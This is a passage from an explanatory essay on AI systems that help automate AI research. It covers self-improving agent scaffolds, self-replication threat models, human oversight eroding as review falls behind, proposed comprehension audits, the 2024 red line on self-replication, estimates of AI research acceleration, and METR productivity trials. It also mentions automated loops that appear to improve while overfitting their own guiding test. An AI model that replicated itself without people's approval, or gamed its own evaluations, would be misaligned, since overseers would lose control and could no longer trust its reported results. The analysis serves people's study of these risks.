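All these systems leave the underlying model unchanged. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents ran experiments on how to train a separate model. They chose which ideas to pursue, drop or combine, and wrote programs for selecting training data, setting rewards or ordering lessons. In the mathematics data task, the average score on the test that guided the agents rose from 45.56% for their early strategies to 54.44%. The chosen strategy also beat random selection by an average of 5.85 percentage points across four tests that the agents never saw. But later gains on the guiding test did not always carry over to the unseen tests, so an automated loop can appear to improve when it is partly overfitting to its own test.

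| System | What agents decide or change | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Their own scaffolding | The model, the tests, the selection rule and how agents look for improvements |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | Their own scaffolding, after comparing several attempts | The model, the tests and the selection rule |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Their own scaffolding and the improvement procedure | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the selection rule |
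| Agentic Data Engineering (2026) | Research directions and the strategy for training another model | Both models, the training set-up, the tests and whether to adopt the result |

None of the four retrains the model that does the improving, and none is self-replicating in the worrying sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine copies and edits its scaffolding, but each new agent runs on the researchers' computers and calls a model that another company hosts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisaged agents that would also train new models, but left this for later because it requires so much computing power. A research group can therefore automate the work of improving scaffolding, but only an organisation with far more resources could automate the whole cycle.

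Within a company, people can drop out of that cycle without anyone deciding to remove them. Suppose a team can properly review 20 changes a day and agents produce 200. The team must either read only a tenth of them or give each a tenth of the attention, even though its members still approve every one. If the results would be the same if the team approved everything automatically, the process no longer depends on the team's judgement, though it may still depend on the company's computers and money.

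Some organisations are moving in this direction. Bodkin and colleagues note that open-source projects have already run automated research loops without humans reviewing the intermediate results. They also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, who describes adopting AI as a series of steps. Cherny thinks Anthropic is approaching the step where agents start most of the other agents, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

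### The case for keeping people involved

A person who takes part in every cycle can, in principle, stop the work at any cycle. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) build on this to argue more broadly that developers should aim for "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together, instead of AI that improves itself alone. They claim that co-improvement would be both faster and safer.

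Weston and Foerster base their argument about speed on the different strengths of people and current models. Models are not yet good enough to do all of AI research, so a system that excludes people loses skills it still needs. Past breakthroughs took human researchers years of false starts, and anything that makes researchers more productive should bring the next one sooner. They also argue that models improve most at the skills developers train them for. Companies have worked hard on coding, but could also train and test models on working with people to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results.

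One safety argument for collaboration between people and models is that it gives people more chances to steer the research. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal without anyone correcting it, whereas researchers who help at every step can see what is changing and redirect the work. People and models could also work together on safety methods and, in the most hopeful case, might develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

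Weston and Foerster present no experiment comparing the two approaches. The case for speed is convincing as long as people and models are good at different things. It also agrees with the basic claim behind the assisted route, that people and a model together can reach a goal before the model could alone. But they expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once waiting for a person slows the research without improving it, a team that cares only about speed will stop waiting.

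The safety case for co-improvement is harder to reconcile with its expected outcome. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, as autonomous self-improvement would. If human help brings that system about sooner, the world has less time to prepare, so the additional human control has to outweigh the lost time. It can do so only if the people involved are willing to stop and know when they should.

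### Competition, misuse and lost understanding

Competition makes companies less willing to stop. A company that pauses suffers all the disadvantages itself, while everyone shares the benefit of the danger it avoids, and a rival may carry on anyway. Some groups have already decided not to keep people in the process. Bodkin and colleagues cite one research agenda for automating AI research without human inspection, and a start-up called Recursive that openly pursues recursive self-improvement. Competition can also favour caution, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise commits the company to stop if a rival does not.

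In cases of deliberate misuse, the sponsor wants the agent to spread and so will not withdraw support when it does. If model weights are openly available, one such sponsor may be enough. If 20 groups could each adapt a model into a replicator, and each has a 95% chance of choosing not to, the chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This assumes that the groups choose independently. Shared laws or norms could improve the odds, but restraint by most developers does little to contain the rest.

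People who are willing to stop may still not notice a reason to. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this by studying code review in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations active in AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on other changes. Combining these figures suggests that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This is a rough estimate because the output and comment figures do not cover exactly the same work.

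Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, and open-source projects may differ from companies. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that received any human review held steady at about 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but the gap vanished when the researchers weighted contributors equally. Employees' accounts are stronger evidence about companies. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they have no idea what they have been doing.

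### Auditing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to detect this loss and act on it. An independent auditor with access to a company's code and records selects a piece of work, such as a change to the training method. At short notice, the people responsible for it attend a meeting that resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. They explain what the work does, how it fails and why they made their choices, without using AI to answer. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed.

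If they fail, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until they close the gap. Repeated failures lead to heavier consequences, such as withdrawing systems already in use and suspending the unit's authority to release new ones. Individuals face no punishment, so they have less reason to hide what they do not know.

The auditors check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

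1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A few random audits can therefore show that understanding has declined across a company, but they are a poor way to catch the one project that matters most. To find such projects, auditors would also look for warning signs, such as large amounts of code with little review.

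No AI company has yet tried the audit scheme. It would help most with gradual automation, where it is meant to stop work that people approve without understanding. In that case, people's loss of understanding is a strong reply to the objection that they can stop the work. Audits could restore some of that understanding, but only if companies accepted the delays. Bodkin and colleagues see a risk that competition will lead companies to weaken the audits. They think companies also have competitive reasons to invest in audits, but that an outside mandate binding all competitors would be the strongest safeguard.

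Audits would help less at a company whose model can replicate as a by-product, because they do not require staff to explain a trained model's inner workings beyond what the industry already understands. A team could describe every line of its training code correctly and still not know that the resulting model can copy itself unless it tested the model. Even so, the objection is strongest here, because the staff control the weights and the computers, and most of them presumably do not want a replicator. Competition and lost understanding make them less likely to stop in time, but they still could.

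Audits would do nothing about people adapting open-weight models, as Bodkin and colleagues accept. They consider the leading companies the greater threat because serious recursive self-improvement needs the best models and vast computing power. That argument is good for recursive self-improvement but weaker for replication, which much smaller models have already achieved in tests. Once a model's weights are published, no single person can stop every adaptation, so the company deciding whether to publish them has the last dependable chance to refuse.

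A sponsor who deliberately misuses the agent can't be counted on to stop and would have no interest in an audit either, but other people could interrupt the sponsorship. Banks can close accounts and cloud companies can shut down rented machines. They can do less if the agent stops relying on those accounts or its copies spread to hardware elsewhere.

### The 2024 red line

The best-known international statement on self-replicating AI came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of a series between Chinese and Western researchers called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify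 AI 'Red Lines'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

Engineers on the assisted route approve the work and help with it, so their work stays within the rule. If they eventually produce an agent that can copy itself alone, that agent breaks the rule, because the rule concerns what a system is able to do. But the rule isn't broken until the agent exists, and it doesn't require the engineers to stop earlier. If people approve and help with every cycle of the research, the process might never break the rule, however capable its models become.

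The rule's key words are open to interpretation. "Human" could mean anyone, so a sponsor's approval would count as much as a regulator's. "Explicit" approval could be a single instruction at the start of a year of automated research. "Assistance" could be as little as paying for the computers. The Fudan researchers announced that their agents had crossed the self-replication red line, but they had told the agents to make copies and provided the machines. Their claim makes sense if the rule is about needing help during the copying, but it is doubtful if earlier permission and preparation count as approval and assistance.

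Rewording the rule to focus on permission would not solve this. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do, but this leaves open who can authorise it and drops the requirement for assistance. Bodkin and colleagues try to strengthen the original rule by arguing that approval is meaningless without understanding. Their audits would make it harder for a company to approve work that nobody there understood, but an engineer who fully understood a self-replicating agent and wanted to build one would still pass.

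The signatories had good reason to allow assisted work, because companies already use AI to help build better AI, and a ban on all such improvement would have outlawed much ordinary research. A narrower rule could forbid anyone to build a system that can copy itself without help, whoever carries out the steps. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the Beijing meeting, describes the proposal in similar terms, as a ban on developing AI systems that can replicate autonomously.

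IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers of the most advanced AI to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. Companies would then have to look for a replication ability before it caused trouble, even if nobody had meant to create one, which would help most with the by-product pathway. Someone who adapts a published model at home, or pays for an agent's first machines, would probably never report to the authorities.

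## How faster coding translates into faster AI progress

Two of the pathways, a model that gains the ability to replicate as a by-product and the gradual automation of a research team, depend on how quickly an AI company's research moves. Anthropic reports that its engineers added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI progress doesn't necessarily speed up by the same factor. On one set of published assumptions, that increase in code makes research on better algorithms about 1.8 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.5 times as fast.

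### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A claim about how much AI speeds up research may refer to any of these:

- Coding speedup is how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding with AI than without it.
- Code output is how many times more code a person produces in total, for instance over a quarter.
- Researcher uplift is how many times more useful research a person produces with AI than without it in the same time.
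- AI progress acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did at an earlier baseline rate.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 of them coding, and AI then provides a coding speedup of eight. If the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, the coding from an old week takes 2.5 hours and everything else still takes 20. An old week's work now takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher does 1.78 old weeks' work in a new week. Code output and researcher uplift are both 1.78, although the coding speedup is eight. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already reached this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

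The researcher need not keep the same mix, however. When code becomes cheap, it makes sense to use more of it, perhaps by testing ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to test. Code output therefore depends on hours as well as speed:

code output = coding speedup × (hours spent coding now ÷ hours spent coding before).

Researcher uplift is harder to measure because it depends on the value of the research, not the number of finished tasks. Suppose AI takes one hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a person 20 hours. The task went 20 times faster, but if nobody would have built the dashboard by hand, the research may have gained almost nothing. METR (2026) therefore asked survey respondents about "speed" uplift separately from "value" uplift, meaning the increase in the value of their work as they or their team would judge it.

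### From code output to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold code output implied about researcher uplift. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them. Kwa used a production function, a formula that economists use to relate what goes into a process to what comes out. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

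research = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and each quantity is a multiple of its level before AI. The number β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code, so other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, stays at its old level of 1. If *M* is code output and *U* is researcher uplift, then

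U = M^β = 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83.

Each doubling of code raises the amount of useful research by about 41%, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

The result depends heavily on β. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of exactly 2. If they spent two thirds, it gives 4. Kwa's conclusion that uplift probably exceeds 2 therefore holds only if coding took up more than a third of research time, even if all the new code is as good as the old. Kwa acknowledges that this share is very uncertain and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

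### Why substitution barely changes the answer

The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes something about how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, since more of one makes up for less of the other. In research, a low elasticity would mean extra code achieves little without more thought about what to test, while a high one would mean researchers can replace some of that thought by writing code to try many possibilities.

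Cobb-Douglas fixes σ at 1. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, allows other values:

research = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, and AI gives a coding speedup of *g*, Kwa shows that

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1).

Nobody outside the company knows *g* or σ, but the published value of *M* is 8, so choosing a value for σ determines *g* and *U*. With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, the formulas reduce to *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *g*² = 8*U*, which give a coding speedup (*g*) of 4.83 and an uplift (*U*) of 2.91. Kwa's results for a range of elasticities are below.

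| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The coding speedup varies enormously down the table while the uplift hardly changes, because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is 0.5, additional code is worth relatively little, so researchers shift their time to other work. For them to still produce eight times as much code, coding must have become extremely fast, which leaves them enough time to do 66% more of their other work. When σ is 2, they spend most of the week coding and do only about a third as much other work, but the additional code makes up for the loss.

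The cancellation is partly luck. For small changes in σ around 1, the change in the natural logarithm of *U* is roughly

β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1).

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, or when *M* is about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that, so the expression equals only 0.08. Elasticity matters more at other levels of code output. If output rose to 20 times the old level, Cobb-Douglas would give an uplift of 4.5, while an elasticity of 2 would give 6.0. Such estimates will become less certain if code output keeps rising.

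The figures also rule out very low elasticities. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only free the half of the week they used to spend coding. They could then do at most twice as much other work and use twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that the true coding speedup is below 23 and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding. If both are true, the elasticity σ is at least 0.5.

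Kwa's method also shows why code output is a better starting point than coding speedup. Someone who knew only that AI had made coding eight times faster would estimate an uplift of 2.2 if the elasticity were 0.5, and 4.5 if it were 2. Total code output is more informative because it also reflects how people spent the time they saved.

### Ways the estimate could be wrong

All of this assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is as valuable as one written in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

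AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable jobs. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing by it reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person to about 4.4, which gives an uplift of about 2.1 in the Cobb-Douglas model. But wordiness probably can't explain most of the recent rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. Wordiness could account for that only if each new model were far wordier than the last, and people who use the models have not noticed much difference.

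Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and redoing a whole statistical analysis for a single check. The CES function already accounts for some of this, because each additional piece of code adds less value as the total grows. Kwa argues that such code can't be worthless if people choose their tasks sensibly. If AI makes someone 25 times faster at a minor task, that task is worth doing instead of ordinary coding by hand only if its output is at least a twenty-fifth as valuable.

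That argument assumes people choose sensibly. Writing code with AI can be fun, and people may do it when reading results or planning the next experiment would help more. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI gets faster, whereas the correction for wordiness is closer to constant.

Kwa tested a less extreme version of the same worry by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds and assuming that AI helps much less with high-stakes code. If each kind had taken half of coding time before AI, the eightfold output would imply a speedup of 22.6 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and researcher uplift would be 2.49. For the divisions Kwa considers plausible, uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, or between 1.84 and 2.08 after also correcting for wordiness.

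Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, found it plausible that uplift had reached 2 but objected to inferring so much from a single measure. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6.

Kwa's assumption that AI gives no help outside coding, however, lowers the estimate. If AI made other work just 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Taking all this into account, Kwa chose a central estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The corrections are uncertain enough that an uplift of 1.6 is hard to rule out, and only the company's internal data on what the code is for could resolve the uncertainty.

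### From researchers to research

Making researchers more productive does not speed up research by the same amount, because they also need computers to test their ideas. If the number of experiments a company can run stays the same, faster researchers will spend more of their time waiting for results or testing less promising ideas.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its Mythos Preview model:

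speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Algorithmic progress means finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Labour here means researcher uplift, in the strict sense that Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. An uplift of 4 means that AI is as useful to the company as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings. This is worth much more than having four times as many employees, who would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed. It also differs from saying that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, since some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick.

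The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the speed of research. Doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. For Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate, with experiment compute unchanged, the result is

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77.

Doubling the speed of research through labour alone would require an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa says an uplift that large basically requires AI to do more than 90% of coding.

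Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and finds labour exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling research speed would take an uplift of 2.7 with an exponent of 0.7, or 10 with an exponent of 0.3. The formula may also fail once either input has grown by more than about 30 times.

### What doubling AI progress means

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from companies training their models with more compute each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because it grows by multiplication, doubling the rate of progress has a larger effect than the phrase suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a doubling of progress as one of the conditions for stronger precautions, and a footnote gives an example of this effect.

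In a baseline year, training compute triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

Now suppose that training compute still grows only 3 times a year, because AI has sped up research but not the building of data centres. For overall progress to go twice as fast, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress at the previous rate, so algorithms must improve three times as fast as before.

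The required factor depends on how much of the baseline progress came from algorithms. If their share, measured in logarithms, is *a*, and growth in training compute does not change, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve

1 + 1/*a*

times as fast. In Anthropic's example *a* is one half, so the factor is 3. Greenblatt thinks algorithms account for about two thirds of progress, which makes it 2.5. It falls to 2 only if training compute contributes nothing.

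Kwa's figure of 3.5 leaves this step out. It is the uplift needed to double the speed of research, but Kwa compares it with Anthropic's threshold, which concerns AI progress as a whole. With Greenblatt's constants, research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress, and that takes an uplift of about 5.3. The same correction applies in the other direction. If research goes 1.77 times as fast and accounts for two thirds of progress, the overall acceleration is

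2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 ≈ 1.5.

If real code output is only 4.4 times the old level after adjusting for wordiness, the acceleration falls to about 1.3. Using Rush's figures, it is about 1.2.

Even an acceleration of 1.5 would cut a one-year lead for the assisted route to eight months.

Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double progress is much larger. Its system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, reported a productivity uplift of around 4 and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much. Greenblatt is very sceptical that an uplift of 40 in the serial sense would only double progress, and notes that an uplift of about 8 is enough in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But Anthropic's number is not far outside Greenblatt's own range of uncertainty. If algorithms supply half of progress, as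 in the policy's example, and the labour exponent is 0.3, the required uplift is 3^(1/0.3), or about 39. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether it used similar assumptions or a looser definition of uplift.

### Working back from faster progress to faster researchers

Kwa's calculation starts with code and ends with the pace of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the opposite direction. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities at the company had been improving about twice as fast as in the previous year. Cotra then asked how much faster researchers must be working if AI was the cause:

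1. Training compute is not growing any faster, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widened this to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Labour and experiment compute matter about equally to research, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Researcher uplift must then be the square of the figure in the first step, or between 4 and 9.
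3. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. After several months of it, the uplift might have to be about 10.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. Like Greenblatt, Cotra means serial uplift, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day.

The third step involves a change over time that the simpler formulas leave out. Previously, companies hired more people and bought more compute every year, which roughly made up for discoveries becoming harder. When research speeds up, discoveries become harder at a faster rate, but the number of people grows only as quickly as before, so AI has to make up the difference.

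Suppose each threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the next one 10% harder to find, and the usual growth in staff and compute offsets the added difficulty from one gain a year. At three gains a year, the difficulty added by the other two is not offset, so after a year research is 1.1², or 1.21, times harder than the usual growth can cover. With a labour exponent of 0.5, uplift would have to rise by a factor of 1.21², or about 1.46, to keep the same pace, for example from 9 to about 13. The 10% is invented, but the example shows that a steady doubling of progress requires researchers to keep getting faster.

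Cotra and Kwa are therefore answering different questions with their figures of 10 and 3.5. The table below gives the uplift needed for a doubling under different assumptions. Every case assumes that discoveries have not yet become harder and that AI does not affect experiment compute.

| What doubles | Share of progress from algorithms | Labour exponent | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress only | does not matter | 0.55 | 3.5 |
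| Algorithmic progress only | does not matter | 0.5 | 4 |
| Overall progress | two thirds | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Overall progress | two thirds | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Overall progress | one half | 0.55 | 7.4 |
| Overall progress | one half | 0.5 | 9 |

The exponents account for little of the disagreement. For doubling algorithmic progress alone, Kwa's method gives a requirement of 3.5 and Cotra's gives 4. Most of the difference arises because Cotra asks what it takes to double overall progress while training compute grows at its old rate. Diminishing returns account for the rest. Cotra's question is the right one for Anthropic's policy, because the policy defines its threshold by overall progress.

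If AI caused only part of the acceleration, it must have provided a smaller uplift. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project analysis, that METR's estimates imply an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Greenblatt's constants, this acceleration corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 3.7.

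The assumption about experiment compute can change the answer even more. Kwa, Greenblatt and Cotra all calculate the required contribution from labour on the assumption that AI does not affect the supply of compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, raising both labour and compute by a factor of 2.5 makes research 2.5 times as fast. An uplift of 2.5 would then be enough to double overall progress, compared with the 5.3 needed if compute does not grow in response. Tadepalli concludes that allowing for this growth in compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of about 80% to below half.

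A smaller share for AI would not make the research any slower. Kwa points out that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about five times as great, although harder discoveries would offset some of the increase.

How much a group gains from AI assistance also depends on its access to compute. Under Greenblatt's exponents, a group whose researchers become ten times as productive does research about 3.5 times as fast if it can't get more computers, and ten times as fast if it also expands its experiment compute tenfold. Outside developers who adapt open-weight models usually can't get more computers, so the same AI assistance would speed up their research much less than a leading company's.

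## What trials and staff surveys show about AI-assisted work

Kwa (2026) estimated researcher uplift from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. A more direct approach is to time people as they work with and without AI, or to ask them how much it helps. The results differ widely. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In March 2026, the typical respondent to a poll of Anthropic's research teams reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Models improved a great deal between those dates, which probably explains some of the difference. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and recent trials probably underestimate it.

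### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real jobs to do on the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens.

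The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and could use AI on 136 of them. After adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was available. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few developers, and effects from 2% to 39% longer fit the data reasonably well.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they predicted the length of individual tasks fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

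The screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. These took up a larger share of developers' time when they used AI, while writing code and looking things up took up a smaller share. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

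The developers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so they could not make AI look good by picking easier work or writing more code than necessary. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Because the tasks took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more code per hour worked. Counting only lines would have shown a coding speedup of about 1.24 times, even though the work got slower.

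The result does not apply to all programming. These developers knew their code extremely well and had to meet strict quality standards, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might help much more on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools are also long out of date. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, while Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, could do tasks that take 12 hours. The trial no longer shows how much current AI tools help, but it is still the best evidence of how badly people can misjudge such tools while using them every day.

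### Why the follow-up probably underestimates the benefit

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

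METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because random assignment would have made them do about half of their tasks by hand. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

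The missing people and tasks are those where developers expected AI to help most, so the trial underestimates the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine jobs that take two hours each by hand and one that takes 20 hours. AI saves 10% of the time on each short job and cuts the long one to two hours. The total falls from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. The actual bias is probably smaller than in this example, since METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. The developer might also never have done the long job by hand, in which case AI did not save 18 hours.

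Other problems were less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran AI agents often did other work while waiting, so they found it hard to tell how long a task had taken. The quality of a few developers' work also differed between conditions, for instance because they wrote more documentation or tests in one than in the other.

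Nobody knows how far to correct the result. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, starts from an overall speedup of 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, raises it to 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That judgement relies on interviews with the participants as well as the measurements, which alone are compatible with no gain.

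METR has considered other designs, but each has a weakness. Assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent this selection of tasks, but the work would be less realistic. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more people to follow the rules.

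An easier method does not require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated time without AI was between 1.5 and 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. But this covers only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, and it depends on a model's estimates for work that nobody did without AI.

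### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical work, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

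One of METR's examples shows how far a little low-value work can inflate the answer about speed. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and gets no help with anything else. Doing the same week's work without AI would take

0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks.

The researcher could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast, even if the website added little to the research. METR found a gap between the answers about speed and those about value, but had expected an even wider one.

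The value questions come closer to measuring researcher uplift, but people find them hard to answer. METR asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of that value people could have delivered without AI in the same time. The two answers should roughly agree, but they often didn't. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need as a replacement. It expected higher numbers for this question because coordination takes time when several people share a job, but the answers were not clearly higher.

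The respondents were not a representative sample. METR found many of them through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the bias that the 2025 trial revealed, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

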